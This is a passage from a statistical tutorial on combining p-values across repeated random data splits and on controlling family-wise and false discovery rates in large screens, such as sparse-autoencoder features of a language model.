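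At α = 0.05, the formula 2 − 2p/α gives a p-value of 0.350 a score of −12, while no p-value can score more than 2, so one bad split can cancel at least six good ones. The proof still works if negative scores count as zero, so an analyst can score the splits that way and report the smallest α at which the average score reaches 1. The last two rows of the table show the results. Ramdas and Wang describe the gain as slight, but in this example it lowers the combined p-value from 0.109, which is twice the mean, to 0.022.

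The median depends only on the middle of the list. If the fifth p-value had been 0.010 instead of 0.006, the result would have been 0.020.

Unlike the median, the adaptive rule can detect a candidate that misses selection in most splits, but it is sensitive to the splits with the smallest p-values. Setting γ_min to 0.05 prevents a single lucky split from producing a discovery when there are 100 splits, but not when there are fewer than 20. In this example, the result of 0.016 depends only on the smallest p-value. Protecting against a single lucky split therefore requires more splits or a higher γ_min.

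In simulations, Meinshausen and colleagues found twice the median less convincing than the adaptive rule, probably because selection in regression often drops a relevant variable, which then has a p-value of 1 in many splits. Vovk and Wang simulated tests on overlapping samples. The arithmetic and geometric means had the most power when the tests shared most of their data, and the geometric mean did well in most settings. But these tests had no selection step, and so no p-values set to 1, which makes the results less relevant to screening.

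The analyst has to choose the rule before seeing the p-values, because computing every row of the table and reporting the smallest number would be another uncorrected search.

### Fisher's method and the smallest p-value

Fisher's method is the best-known way to combine p-values. It adds up −2 log p over the B tests and compares the sum to a chi-square distribution with 2B degrees of freedom. For the ten p-values, the sum is 93.8 and the combined p-value is about one in 60 billion.

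This number is meaningless because Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and the ten splits reuse the same items. In the extreme case where every split gives the same p-value, Fisher's method with ten splits would reject at the 5% level whenever that p-value was 0.21 or less, so its false-positive rate would be 21%. With more and more splits, the rate would approach 37%. An analyst could make the evidence look stronger just by running more splits.

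Reporting the smallest p-value is also invalid, for the same reason as rerunning a split until it gives a good result. If the ten p-values were independent, the smallest would be below 0.05 in 40% of cases under the null hypothesis. Dependence usually reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of splits does make it valid. This is the Bonferroni correction, or Q(γ) with γ = 1/B. In the example it gives 0.004, which is lower than any result in the first column of the table. However, it depends on a single split, so a second analyst with ten new splits could easily get a very different answer, which is the p-value lottery that repeated splitting was meant to end. Vovk and Wang saw this instability in their simulations, where the rule sometimes gave very small p-values and sometimes very large ones in the same setting.

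Some researchers err on the side of caution instead. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a test of whether a language model was trained on a particular collection of texts. The test combines 52 measures of how familiar each text is to the model. The researchers used one part of the data to weight the measures and the other part for a t-test comparing the suspect texts with texts that can't have been in the training data. They repeated this with ten random seeds, noted that the tests were dependent, and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀).

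This formula never gives a result smaller than the largest p-value, so it is valid but extremely conservative. For the ten p-values in the example it gives 0.47, while taking the largest p-value, which is also valid, would give 0.35. The formula did little harm in the original application because the signals were so strong. All 20 collections that the models had been trained on gave p-values below the chosen threshold of 0.1, many of them around 10⁻³⁰.

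Researchers who write that a finding held up under every seed are informally using the largest p-value. Mattner (2010), in *Combining individually valid and conditionally i.i.d. P-variables*, discusses a genetics example in which Li and Graubard picked one person at random from each household, repeated this ten times and reported that the results were consistent. He notes that this could count as using the largest p-value, but only if they had chosen that rule before looking at the ten results.

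### The cost of allowing for any dependence

Mattner also shows that independently drawn splits justify a somewhat smaller factor for the median. For a given dataset, let s be the probability that a random split gives a p-value of at most u. Among n independent splits, the number with a p-value of at most u has a binomial distribution with success probability s. The probability that this number is at least k is at most c × s, where c is the largest ratio of that probability to s over all values of s. Under the null hypothesis, s averages at most u over datasets, so c times the k-th smallest p-value is a valid p-value.

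For the fifth of ten p-values, the factor c is about 1.40, so the combined p-value in the example falls from 0.012 to 0.0084. The factor approaches 2 as the number of splits grows. The smaller factor doesn't contradict the result about exchangeability, because independence given the data is a stronger condition than exchangeability. This condition fails if the analyst uses each split twice with the halves swapped, and the factor is then 2 again.

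Mattner's own application was a study of seven primate species in a national park in Cameroon. The observers had recorded 612 groups over 217 days, and a test of whether the species associated with one another gave a p-value of 0.006. But the observers might have counted some groups twice in one day. The researchers therefore picked one group per day at random, computed the p-value, and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-values had a median of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.7. Using the factor of 1.846 for 1,000 repetitions, they reported a combined p-value of 0.06.

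Even so, the rules can be much weaker than a test on the undivided data. Take the feature with z = 5 from the sentiment screen. If the analyst keeps the 100 strongest features in each split, this feature is selected for testing in about four splits out of five. Over many splits, twice the median p-value is about 0.003 and the adaptive rule gives about 0.004, compared with 0.0000006 on the undivided data. Multiplying by 100 for the number of selected features puts both results far above 0.05. A single split would find this feature about 32% of the time, whereas the multi-split procedure would consistently miss it, so analysts using that procedure would agree only because they all missed the feature.

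Guo and Shah report similar cases in which a single split has more power than a combination of many, a problem that DiCiccio and colleagues had already pointed out. Most of the loss can come from allowing for the worst possible dependence. Suppose the analyst skips selection, tests the feature in every split and averages the z-statistics. The average is about 3.5. With many splits, its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about 0.71, because the statistics from two random halves have a correlation of one half. Dividing the average by this standard deviation gives about 5, the same as on the undivided data, so splitting itself loses no power. A rule that is valid under any dependence instead requires the average to exceed 3.29, twice the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645, and the feature only just passes. The doubling is necessary in general, because comparing the average with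 1.645 can produce a false-positive rate of 10% in a nominal 5% test.

Analysts often can't work out the right standard deviation, and the average may not follow a normal distribution. Guo and Shah take an example from Kim and Ramdas in which the selection half determines a direction and the test half is used to test whether the data's mean in that direction is non-zero. Each split gives a roughly normal statistic under the null hypothesis, but the average over 200 splits is clearly not normal, even in large samples.

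One solution is to estimate the dependence between splits from the data. The analyst draws many smaller subsamples, repeats the whole splitting procedure on each one, and records how the statistics from different splits vary together. The analyst then replaces the statistics by their ranks and converts the ranks to the distribution that a single split would have under the null hypothesis. This keeps the estimated dependence but removes any real effect that would otherwise distort the comparison. In large samples, the false-positive rate approaches the chosen level instead of staying far below it. The method takes a lot of computation because every subsample needs its own set of splits. That is manageable for correlations between features and labels, but hardly for a pipeline in which a language model writes new descriptions each time.

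A combined p-value from a limited number of splits still varies somewhat with the seed, whatever combining rule the analyst uses. For tests based on estimates averaged over splits, *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) gives a way to measure this variation. The analyst chooses a small probability β and computes a margin from the data. If a second analyst splits the same data afresh, the probability that their p-value exceeds the first by more than this margin is about β.

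## Adding splits one at a time and deciding when to stop

The rules above combine a finished batch of p-values. In practice, analysts run the splits one at a time and will want to stop once the answer looks clear. Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2025) show in *Combining exchangeable p-values* that stopping this way is valid when the p-values are exchangeable. They apply a combining rule to the first p-value alone, then to the first two, the first three and so on, and keep the smallest result, with no extra correction for the search.

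Suppose the ten p-values from the earlier example arrived in the order shown below. When the number of splits is even, we take the median to be the lower of the two middle values.

| Splits so far | New p-value | Twice the median | Twice the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.0069 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.350 | 0.012 | 0.152 |
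| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.006 | 0.127 |
| 7 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.108 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.109 |

Both rules give their smallest combined p-value after two splits. The median rule gives 0.0018, compared with 0.012 over all splits, and the mean rule gives 0.0069, compared with 0.109. The drop is largest for the mean rule because a later split produced a p-value of 0.350, which raises the full average.

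### Why the search is free

Each combining rule rejects when the average score across splits reaches 1, where a score is an e-value multiplied by α. Under the null hypothesis, Markov's inequality limits the probability of this to α for a single average. Gasparin and colleagues use a stronger version due to Ramdas and Manole. If the scores are exchangeable, the probability that the average of the first m scores reaches 1 for at least one m is still at most α.

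To see why, suppose we start with the average of all the scores and remove the splits one at a time, from last to first, until only the first is left. Because the scores are exchangeable, each score still in the average is equally likely to be removed next, so the expected average after a removal equals the current average. If we stop as soon as the average is 1 or more, or when only the first split is left, the expected average at the stopping point is still at most α. Since the average is never negative, the probability that it is 1 or more at that point is at most α.

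An analyst may therefore compute twice the median of all the p-values so far after each split, and stop once the result is 0.05 or less. Unlike rerunning a single split until it gives a small enough p-value, this keeps every earlier split in the calculation, including those with large p-values.

The analyst has to treat all splits alike. Changing the split ratio, the discriminator or the instructions for writing descriptions partway through would break exchangeability. So would using each split twice with the halves swapped, because two p-values from the same split are related differently than two from different splits. Shuffling the p-values would restore exchangeability, as Gasparin and colleagues point out, but the analyst can do this only once the set is complete.

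### The lottery returns

Exchangeability helps only a rule that depends on the order of the p-values, so reordering the same ten can change the result. Over all possible orders, the running median rule gives 0.0008, 0.0018, 0.004, 0.006 or 0.012, each with probability one fifth. This is equivalent to doubling one of the five smallest p-values, chosen at random.

Adding more splits doesn't fix this. Take the feature with z = 5 on all 4,096 sentences of the sentiment screen, and suppose the analyst tests it in every split. As the analyst adds splits, twice the median p-value settles at about 0.0008 for every seed. The running version also settles, but at a value that depends heavily on the first few splits. In 95% of runs it ends between 0.000002 and 0.0008. Gasparin and colleagues suggest stopping when the combined p-value stabilises, which is valid, but a second analyst's p-value may stabilise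 at a different value.

The analyst also has to fix the order of the p-values in advance. An analyst who could rearrange them would put the smallest first and report twice its value. With ten independent p-values and no real effect, the reported value would be 0.05 or less 22% of the time. The natural choice is to announce a seed beforehand and use the order in which it generates the splits.

Averaging e-values avoids the problem, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the splits and needs no factor of 2. In Vovk's version, the analyst estimates the effect from the selection half. The e-value is the likelihood of the test half under that estimate divided by its likelihood under no effect. With equal halves this is exp(z₁z₂ − z₁²/2), where z₁ and z₂ are the statistics on the selection and test halves. For the feature with z = 5, the average over many splits is about 1,140. Its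 reciprocal, 0.0009, is nearly the same as twice the median p-value and equally stable, so the analyst loses almost nothing here by using e-values. Both results are still much larger than the 0.0000006 from the undivided data.

### Learning how the splits depend on one another

Rank-transformed subsampling, the method by Guo and Shah described earlier, can close much of that gap by estimating the dependence between splits from subsamples. Each subsample contains about n/log n of the n items. The analyst converts the ranks, then averages the statistics within each subsample. The p-value is the share of these averages that exceed the average over the splits of the full data.

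Without the ranks, a real effect would bias this comparison, and the bias disappears very slowly as the data grow. In typical cases it is proportional to 1/√(log n), where n is the number of items, and this factor is still about a quarter at ten million items.

A simple case shows how much power is at stake. Suppose the z-statistics from different splits are jointly normal with a correlation of one half, and a feature's z on the test half averages 2 over datasets. At a one-sided 5% level, Guo and Shah's formulas give the following results:

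- A single split finds the feature 64% of the time, and two analysts with the same data disagree 31% of the time.
- The average over 200 splits, compared with the correct critical value, finds it 88% of the time, and the analysts disagree less than 2% of the time.
- The same average, compared with the doubled critical value that is valid under any dependence, finds it only 3% of the time.

In practice the correct critical value is unknown, but the subsamples provide a good estimate of it. Guo and Shah simulated a test of whether a three-dimensional average is zero, and their method had almost the same power as an ideal test that uses the true null distribution. Two runs on the same data gave conflicting results less than 5% of the time, compared with up to 30% for single splits. They also tested whether gene-expression data from 111 kidney tumours formed more than one cluster. Two of the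 three known subtypes were hard to separate with single splits, but averaging over 6,000 splits gave stable p-values and a clear separation.

Trying several combining rules and reporting the best result is normally invalid. Guo and Shah also use the subsamples to correct for this choice, by estimating how good the best result tends to look when the null hypothesis is true. In their cluster simulations, the corrected test did about as well as the better of two rules, the average and the minimum, in each setting.

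The method needs stronger assumptions than the rules for arbitrary dependence. The items must be independent draws from one distribution, and the guarantee holds only in large samples. The statistic from a single split must also have a known, continuous distribution under the null hypothesis. The usual screening convention violates this last condition, because a candidate that goes unselected in most splits has a p-value of exactly 1 in those splits. The method therefore suits features that the analyst tests in every split. It also suits the design in which each prompt group is a candidate, since each group then gets a description and a test in every split.

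### Stopping when two analysts would agree

Ritzwoller and Romano (2024), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, start from the agreement they want and work out how many splits it takes. The user sets a tolerance ξ and an error rate β. The procedure then adds splits until two independent runs on the same data would differ by more than ξ with probability of only about β:

1. Run at least ten splits and average the statistic of interest, such as the p-value.
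2. Estimate the variance of this average as s²/g, where g is the number of splits so far and s is the standard deviation of the statistic across them.
3. Stop if s²/g is at most ½(ξ/z)², where z is 1.96 for β = 0.05. Otherwise add one more split and return to step 2.

The factor of one half is there because the difference between two independent averages has twice the variance of one average. Solving for g gives about 2s²(z/ξ)² splits, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many splits.

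One of their applications uses data from Chakravorty and colleagues on 890 vocational trainees in two Indian states to test whether information about prospective jobs made trainees more likely to be employed five months after training. The analysis divided the trainees at random into five parts and adjusted the results in each part with a model trained on the other four. Across random divisions, the estimated effect ranged from 0.094 at the 5th percentile to 0.131 at the 95th. With a typical standard error of 0.054, this variation was enough to change whether the effect counted as significant.

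With a tolerance of 0.001 on the p-value and an error rate of 5%, the procedure used 861 splits on average. Ritzwoller and Romano ran it 2,000 times and estimated that two runs would agree to within 0.001 in 94.5% of cases, close to the intended 95%. Two other applications needed more splits, even with a looser tolerance of 0.01. A comparison of groups receiving cash transfers in Kenya took 1,361 on average, and a test on agricultural loans in Mali took 2,795. By the formula above, 50 splits in the Mali study would have achieved a tolerance of only about 0.07.

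Even a stable average of p-values has to be doubled, which gives about 0.04 in the job-information study. The doubled average is valid whenever the procedure stops, because it can't be smaller than Gasparin and colleagues' running minimum. Ritzwoller and Romano also show that several standard rules for combining splits remain valid with their stopping procedure. For the median, the analyst has to estimate the variance in step 2 by resampling the p-values obtained so far (bootstrapping).

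The error rate is accurate only if the tolerance is small enough to require many splits, roughly 500 or more in their experiments. They recommend running 20 or 30 splits first, using these to predict how many splits each of several tolerances would need, and choosing a tolerance that needs more than 500.

With the median rule, a candidate passes when at least half of the splits have a p-value no larger than half the corrected threshold. In a large screen, the analyst could stabilise this share of splits instead of the p-value, because the corrected threshold is often too small for a tolerance on the p-value to work well. For example, a tolerance of 0.001 is useless if the corrected threshold is 0.0005. For a share near one half, a tolerance of five percentage points takes about 770 splits.

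An analyst can run the whole procedure with several seeds and report the best result, but gains much less by doing so when the results are nearly identical.

### Are 50 splits enough?

Fifty splits is a common choice. Meinshausen and colleagues used it in their simulations, and so did Guo and Shah in their cluster simulations. Candidates closer to the threshold need more splits. Suppose 60% of all possible splits give a candidate a p-value of 0.025 or less. Under the median rule at the 5% level, two analysts who draw their own splits will disagree on whether it passes about 28% of the time with 10 splits, 11% with 50 and 0.3% with 200. If the share is 52%, they will disagree about 39% of the time even with 200 splits. A family of thousands is likely to contain some candidates this close to the threshold, so the analyst should report the share of splits at or below 0.025 for each candidate,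 as well as whether it passed.

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* gives a more demanding guideline for reproducible p-values, which is to use about as many repetitions as items. For the sentiment screen, that would be about 4,000.

### How large should the test half be?

A larger selection half finds the right candidates more often, but leaves less data for testing them. Cox's calculations, which Vovk reproduces, show how the balance shifts. They give the probability that a single split picks the one group with a real effect and gets a significant result:

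| Number of groups and test level | 20% for selection | 40% for selection | 60% for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 1% level | 80% | 75% | 57% |
| Ten groups, 1% level | 54% | 64% | 53% |
| Ten groups, 10% level | 60% | 79% | 82% |

More candidates favour using more of the data for selection, while a stricter test level favours using more for testing. Large screens have both many candidates and a strict test level, so the two effects partly cancel. If we keep the 100 strongest features and apply Bonferroni to them, the earlier feature with z = 5 passes in 30%, 34% and 32% of splits when selection uses 30%, 40% and 50% of the sentences. It passes in only 20% of splits when selection uses 20% of the sentences, and in 8% when selection uses 80%. Any ratio near the middle is reasonable, but no ratio makes a single split reliable here.

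The ratio matters less when the analyst averages statistics over many splits and knows how those statistics depend on one another, because every item is then used for testing in some splits. Guo and Shah found that the power of their test hardly changed with the ratio. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* favours repeated cross-fitting, which divides the data into several parts and uses each part once to test a model trained on the others. Each model trains on 50% of the data with two parts and 90% with ten. Using twenty parts raises this only to 95%, and the normal approximation may become poor if the number of parts is large relative to the sample.

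This method estimates how well learned models perform on average, and its ordinary confidence intervals can fail when the model does no better than a simple baseline. This is often the null hypothesis, so the analyst needs the paper's separate test for that case. Rules that combine separate p-values face the same trade-off. With only 10% of the data for testing, few splits would give a small p-value, and combining them couldn't make up for that.

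### What can be stored and what must be repeated

The computing time for a split depends on which steps the analyst has to repeat. In the sentiment screen, the language model and the SAE process each sentence only once, producing a table with 4,096 rows and 32,768 columns. Each new split only requires new averages from this table, so thousands of splits are practical and there is little reason to stop at 50. Guo and Shah's method, with its default settings, would draw 800 subsamples of 492 sentences, so 50 splits in each would require 40,000 small tests per feature.

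The model comparison is different because every split needs new descriptions. With 200 prompt groups, 50 splits would need 10,000 descriptions. At the 120 to 400 ratings per description that Pope and colleagues collected, they would need 1.2 to 4 million ratings. Rank-transformed subsampling with the same 40,000 repetitions would need 8 million descriptions. Storing and rearranging the ratings of existing descriptions doesn't help, because the items those descriptions were based on would end up in the new test halves.

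The running rule of Gasparin and colleagues is most useful with only 3 to 10 splits, as in the neural-network tests by Dai and colleagues, because it lets the analyst stop early when the evidence is already strong. But its result then depends heavily on the first splits. If agreement between analysts matters more, it is better to use a single frozen list of descriptions and spend the remaining budget on more test items.

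### Same data or new data

A result is reproducible, in Ritzwoller and Romano's sense, if a second analyst with the same data and a new seed gets nearly the same answer. Replication means that a second team finds the effect again in new data. Adding splits reduces the randomness that comes from splitting the data, but not the randomness that comes from sampling it.

In the earlier case where z averages 2, the average of L split statistics has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/L over new datasets. The 0.5/L term comes from the splits and disappears as L grows, leaving the 0.5 that comes from the data. With 200 splits, two analysts who share a dataset disagree less than 2% of the time, but two teams with separate datasets of the same size disagree about 21% of the time. Using 10,000 splits would reduce the first rate to about 0.2%, but only more data would reduce the second.

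For the same reason, a false discovery can be reproducible. If a feature happens to be more active in the positive sentences of this sample, most random halves of the sample will show the same pattern, and every analyst will find it.

The three complete runs by Pope and colleagues fall between the two definitions, because the prompts stayed the same but the sampled answers could differ. More splits within each run would reduce only part of the variation between runs. Measuring that part would require storing one set of answers and repeating only the splitting and the later steps.

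## Controlling errors over the whole family

Combining splits gives each candidate one p-value, but a screen tests thousands of candidates, so the analyst still has to correct for their number. There are two possible orders of work:

1. Correct, then combine. The analyst multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates chosen in that split, combines the results for each candidate, and reports every candidate whose combined p-value is at most α.
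2. Combine, then correct. The analyst combines each candidate's raw p-values and then applies Bonferroni, BH or BY to the combined p-values of the whole family.

The two orders give different results because they multiply by different factors. Multiplying by the same factor before or after combining would give the same result, since twice the median scales in proportion to the p-values. If every split of the sentiment screen chooses 50 features, the first order multiplies by 50 and the second by 32,768. A feature with a median raw p-value of 0.0004 then gets 2 × 50 × 0.0004 = 0.04 under the first order, which passes at the 5% level, and about 26 under the second, which is capped at 1.

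In one design for the model comparison, each prompt group is a candidate, so every split tests all 200 groups and both factors are 200. With 200 held-out ratings per group, doubling the median p-value raises the AUC a group needs only from about 0.64 to 0.65.

### Why the smaller factor is enough

*P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* proves that the first order controls the FWER. If the analyst rejects every hypothesis whose combined p-value is at most α, using either a quantile fixed in advance or the adaptive rule, the probability of any false discovery is at most α in large samples, whatever the number of splits. In regression, the selection step must keep every relevant variable with probability approaching 1 as the data grow, and it must choose fewer variables than half the number of observations. Neither condition is necessary when each candidate's test does not involve the others,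 and the result then holds at any sample size for which the single-split p-values are valid.

The proof extends the Markov argument for one candidate. Suppose the analyst uses twice the median at the 5% level, and one split chooses k candidates. A candidate's corrected p-value is 0.025 or less only if its raw p-value is at most 0.025/k. For a candidate with no effect, this has probability at most 0.025/k, whatever the selection half contained. The split chose at most k such candidates, so the chance that any of them gets a corrected p-value of 0.025 or less is at most k × 0.025/k = 2.5%.

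On average, then, at most 2.5% of splits contain such an error. A false discovery must have a corrected p-value of 0.025 or less in at least half of the splits, so it can occur only when at least half of the splits contain an error. By Markov's inequality, this happens in at most 5% of datasets.

The number k cancels, and the size of the family never appears. The candidates and their number can therefore differ between splits, and the analyst doesn't need a complete list in advance. If a language model wrote 30 descriptions in one split and 80 in another, the analyst would multiply the p-values by 30 in the first and by 80 in the second. Each description still needs a fixed null hypothesis and a matching rule that does not depend on the test results. The analyst also has to count every candidate tested, including those with poor results on the test half.

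The argument only requires each split to control its own FWER. Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni that never makes fewer discoveries, would therefore also work. BH would not, because it can produce a false discovery in far more than 2.5% of splits.

Combining the raw p-values first and then correcting only for the candidates that most splits selected is not valid, because which candidates those are depends on the whole dataset, including the test halves. Suppose that the features in the sentiment screen are independent of one another and unrelated to the label, and that each split keeps the 100 strongest. On average, about one feature per dataset will be selected in more than half of the splits. Correcting only for the number of such features would give a false discovery in roughly 19% of datasets at a nominal 5% level. Correcting for every candidate selected at least once is valid,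 but it is never more powerful than correcting within each split.

With a Bonferroni correction inside each split, the expected number of false discoveries is also at most α. Meinshausen and colleagues point out that this allows a looser target. If the corrected p-values aren't capped at 1, reporting every candidate with a combined value of 1 or less gives at most one false discovery on average. With 50 features per split, a median raw p-value of 0.01 is then low enough for a feature to be reported. This may suit an exploratory screen in which following up one false lead takes little effort.

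### The screening assumption in regression

In regression, the test of a variable depends on which other variables are in the model. Suppose an outcome equals variable A plus noise, and variable B has a correlation of 0.6 with A but no effect of its own. A, B and the noise each have variance 1. If the selection half keeps both variables, B's true coefficient in the test half is 0. If it drops A, B's coefficient becomes 0.6, because B picks up part of A's effect. With 100 observations in the test half, the standard error is about 0.13, so B will probably have a z near 4.7 and look like a clear discovery.

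Schultheiss, Renaux and Bühlmann (2020), in *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference*, explain that when this happens, the multi-split procedure tests the null hypothesis that a variable's coefficient is 0 in every submodel chosen by the splits. When a submodel lacks a relevant variable, generally none of the submodel's coefficients is exactly 0. Nearly every null hypothesis is therefore false, which makes the test valid but uninteresting.

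Dezeure and colleagues give a version of the theorem for finite samples. If each split misses a relevant variable with probability at most δ, the FWER over B splits is at most α + Bδ. With α = 5%, δ = 0.001 and 50 splits, this bound is 10%. It is pessimistic for the median rule. If we add δ to the chance of an error in each split and apply Markov's inequality as before, we get a bound of α + 2δ, or 5.2%, for any number of splits.

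The larger problem is that δ may not be small. Dezeure and colleagues call exact screening "rather unrealistic" in practice. The usual guarantees for it require every relevant coefficient to exceed some minimum size, but the test is meant to determine whether a coefficient differs from 0 at all. Bühlmann and Mandozzi proposed a weaker condition, which requires a gap between large and small coefficients and only a few small ones, but this also makes assumptions about the unknown coefficients.

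A screen that tests one candidate at a time doesn't need the screening assumption. If feature B is associated with the label only because it often appears together with feature A, B's null hypothesis is still false, and reporting B is correct whether or not A was also selected for testing. The claim is weaker, though, because the screen will report both features without showing which one matters. An analyst who puts all the selected features or descriptions into one regression to separate them needs the screening assumption again.

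### What the simulations found

Meinshausen and colleagues compared the single-split and multi-split procedures on three kinds of data: 100 observations with 100 simulated variables, 100 observations with 1,000, and gene-expression measurements for 4,088 genes in 71 bacterial samples. They simulated 50 datasets per setting, with 5 or 10 variables affecting the outcome in each. The single-split procedure exceeded the intended FWER of 5% in nearly all settings, sometimes by a large margin. The multi-split procedure exceeded it in only a few, and it usually found slightly more of the relevant variables.

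Another set of simulations, with 100 observations and 200 variables, compared the multi-split procedure with the adaptive Lasso, a popular regression method that sets many coefficients to 0 but doesn't control false discoveries. The table shows the average number of relevant variables each method found when all relevant variables had equal coefficients.

| Variance explained by the relevant variables | Multi-split, 5 relevant | Adaptive Lasso, 5 relevant | Multi-split, 10 relevant | Adaptive Lasso, 10 relevant |
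|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 2.22 | 0.02 | 2.52 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 4.64 | 0.10 | 7.46 |
| 80% | 4.90 | 5.00 | 2.14 | 9.96 |
| 94% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 9.92 | 10.00 |

With weak signals, the multi-split procedure found almost nothing. The adaptive Lasso found more relevant variables in every row where the multi-split procedure missed some, but it also picked between 10 and 31 irrelevant variables per dataset. Over all 16 settings, including those with unequal coefficients, the multi-split procedure made a false discovery in 7 of 800 datasets. That error rate of about 1%, against a target of 5%, suggests that the procedure is stricter than necessary and loses some power as a result.

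The improvement over the single split probably doesn't extend to screens that test one candidate at a time. Schultheiss and colleagues also found that the FWER of single splits exceeded 5% in a similar simulation, and they trace the excess to splits that missed a relevant variable. Irrelevant variables then take its place, often different ones in different splits, so few pass in enough splits to survive the combination. In a one-at-a-time screen, missing one candidate doesn't invalidate the tests of the others, and a single split already keeps the FWER at 5%. Repeating the split can still make the result more reproducible, but it isn't needed to control the FWER.

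Combining p-values can't filter out an irrelevant variable that repeatedly stands in for the same missing variable. With the adaptive rule and its usual limit γ_min of 0.05, standing in for it in 5% of the splits can be enough to produce a false positive. Schultheiss and colleagues found that this sometimes led to poor error control, so they also tried a limit of 0.3, which had the lower error rate in their main simulation.

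Schultheiss and colleagues also tried to recover some of the power that splitting loses. They used data carving, a method by Fithian and colleagues that uses the selection half again in the test and discards only the information that determined the selection, and repeated it over 50 splits. On the bacterial data with two relevant genes, the best repeated version that kept the FWER within 5% had a power of 69%, compared with 42% for carving with one split. In their other main simulation, repeated carving had a power of 51%, compared with 59% for one split. Carving requires an exact mathematical description of how the data led to the selection. Such a description exists for the Lasso, which these simulations used for selection, but not for a language model that reads responses and writes descriptions.

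The multi-split procedure also did well in a broader comparison by Dezeure and colleagues, which mostly used 100 observations and 500 variables. With 15 relevant variables, several competing methods had FWERs that were too high in the harder settings, and the multi-split procedure controlled errors best. Its power was generally lower, however.

### Controlling the FDR instead

A researcher who expects many discoveries may prefer to limit the share that are false. Meinshausen and colleagues give a rule for this that resembles BH. The researcher sorts the combined p-values, finds the largest rank i at which P₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q, and reports the first i candidates. Unlike BH, the rule doesn't divide by the size of the family, because the p-values already contain a correction from each split.

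The rule keeps the FDR at or below q × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), where m is the size of the family. It can report a candidate whose combined p-value lies between (i − 1)q and iq only in a list of at least i discoveries. If that candidate has no effect, it therefore adds at most 1/i to the share of false discoveries. On average, at most iq candidates with no effect have combined p-values of iq or less. In the worst case, each interval of width q contains q of them on average, and their contributions add up to the bound.

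To bring the FDR back to q, the analyst divides q by this sum, as in BY. For 32,768 features the sum is about 11, so at q = 5% the thresholds are 0.0046, 0.0091, 0.0137 and so on. A single strong feature would need a combined p-value of at most 0.0046, whereas 0.05 is enough under FWER control. The FDR rule is more lenient only from the eleventh discovery onwards.

The analyst can reduce this penalty because, in the proof, the sum only has to run up to the largest possible number of discoveries. If each split chooses 50 features and the analyst uses twice the median, at most 100 features can have a combined p-value below 1, because each must be chosen in at least half of the splits. If the analyst never reports a feature with a combined p-value of 1, the sum can stop at 100, where it is about 5.2. The FDR rule then becomes more lenient from the sixth discovery onwards.

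In simulations, the multi-split FDR rule by Meinshausen and colleagues kept the FDR below 5% and often close to 0. Its power was close to that of BH on the undivided data, and higher when there were nearly as many variables as observations. This advantage arises because estimating many regression coefficients at once makes each one less precise. The sentiment screen wouldn't benefit, because it tests features one at a time, so adding features doesn't make any single test noisier. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (Sun, Cai and Zhong, 2025) introduces a method that combines rankings of the candidates instead of their p-values, and uses the multi-split rule as a baseline. The new method had more power at an FDR level of 10%, with 50 splits and 50 relevant variables.

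### Plain BH on the combined p-values

BH is the usual choice for large screens, so an analyst might combine the raw p-values and then apply BH to the whole family. BH's guarantee covers independent p-values and some forms of dependence. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) describes one of these forms, a positive dependence called PRDS. Roughly, PRDS means that a larger p-value for a candidate with no effect never makes small p-values for the others more likely.

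Combined p-values may not meet either condition. All candidates share the same items, and some features tend to be active when others are not. Selection can add negative dependence, because if each split keeps the 50 strongest features, one feature can be included only if another is excluded. Even if the p-values within each split satisfied PRDS, their medians over many splits might not. Meinshausen and colleagues say that in regression it would take "a big leap of faith" to assume any such condition.

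Testing the procedure on features known to have no effect can't settle whether PRDS holds either. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that PRDS also restricts how the p-values of real effects relate to those of features with no effect, which is an unusual requirement for a multiple-testing method.

Until recently, many statisticians believed that BH kept the FDR at or below the chosen level for two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics, whatever the correlations between them. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, reports that Dobriban disproved this in 2026 with an example whose FDR was above 1.04% at a level of 1%. Lei then constructed worse cases. At a level of 5%, the FDR can come arbitrarily close to or exceed 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. For one-sided tests at a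 level of 1%, the corresponding figure is 1.8%.

These are worst cases, and BH comes much closer to its target in ordinary ones. Lyu and Wang study one-sided tests with a fixed number of candidates. They show that as the level becomes very small, BH's FDR can stay above its value under independence only if at least one candidate with no effect is almost perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, with another candidate. An SAE with near-duplicate features could contain such a pair. Their results and Lei's concern ordinary p-values, not medians over splits. Doubling the median usually makes the combined p-value larger than necessary, so plain BH is probably conservative in most screens. An analyst who wants a guarantee can use BY or the multi-split rule.

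Newer procedures improve on both BH and BY. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) gives a closed version of BY that also allows any dependence and makes at least as many discoveries. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) does the same for BH, but the proof still requires positive dependence. An analyst who combines first and corrects afterwards can therefore replace BY with its closed version, though it takes longer to compute.

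### The cost for 32,768 features

In the sentiment screen, suppose an analyst first combines each feature's p-values across splits by doubling their median, then applies Bonferroni at the 5% level. To pass, a feature needs a median raw p-value of at most 0.05/(2 × 32,768), or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Choosing 50 features in each split and correcting within the split raises this threshold to 0.0005, 655 times as high.

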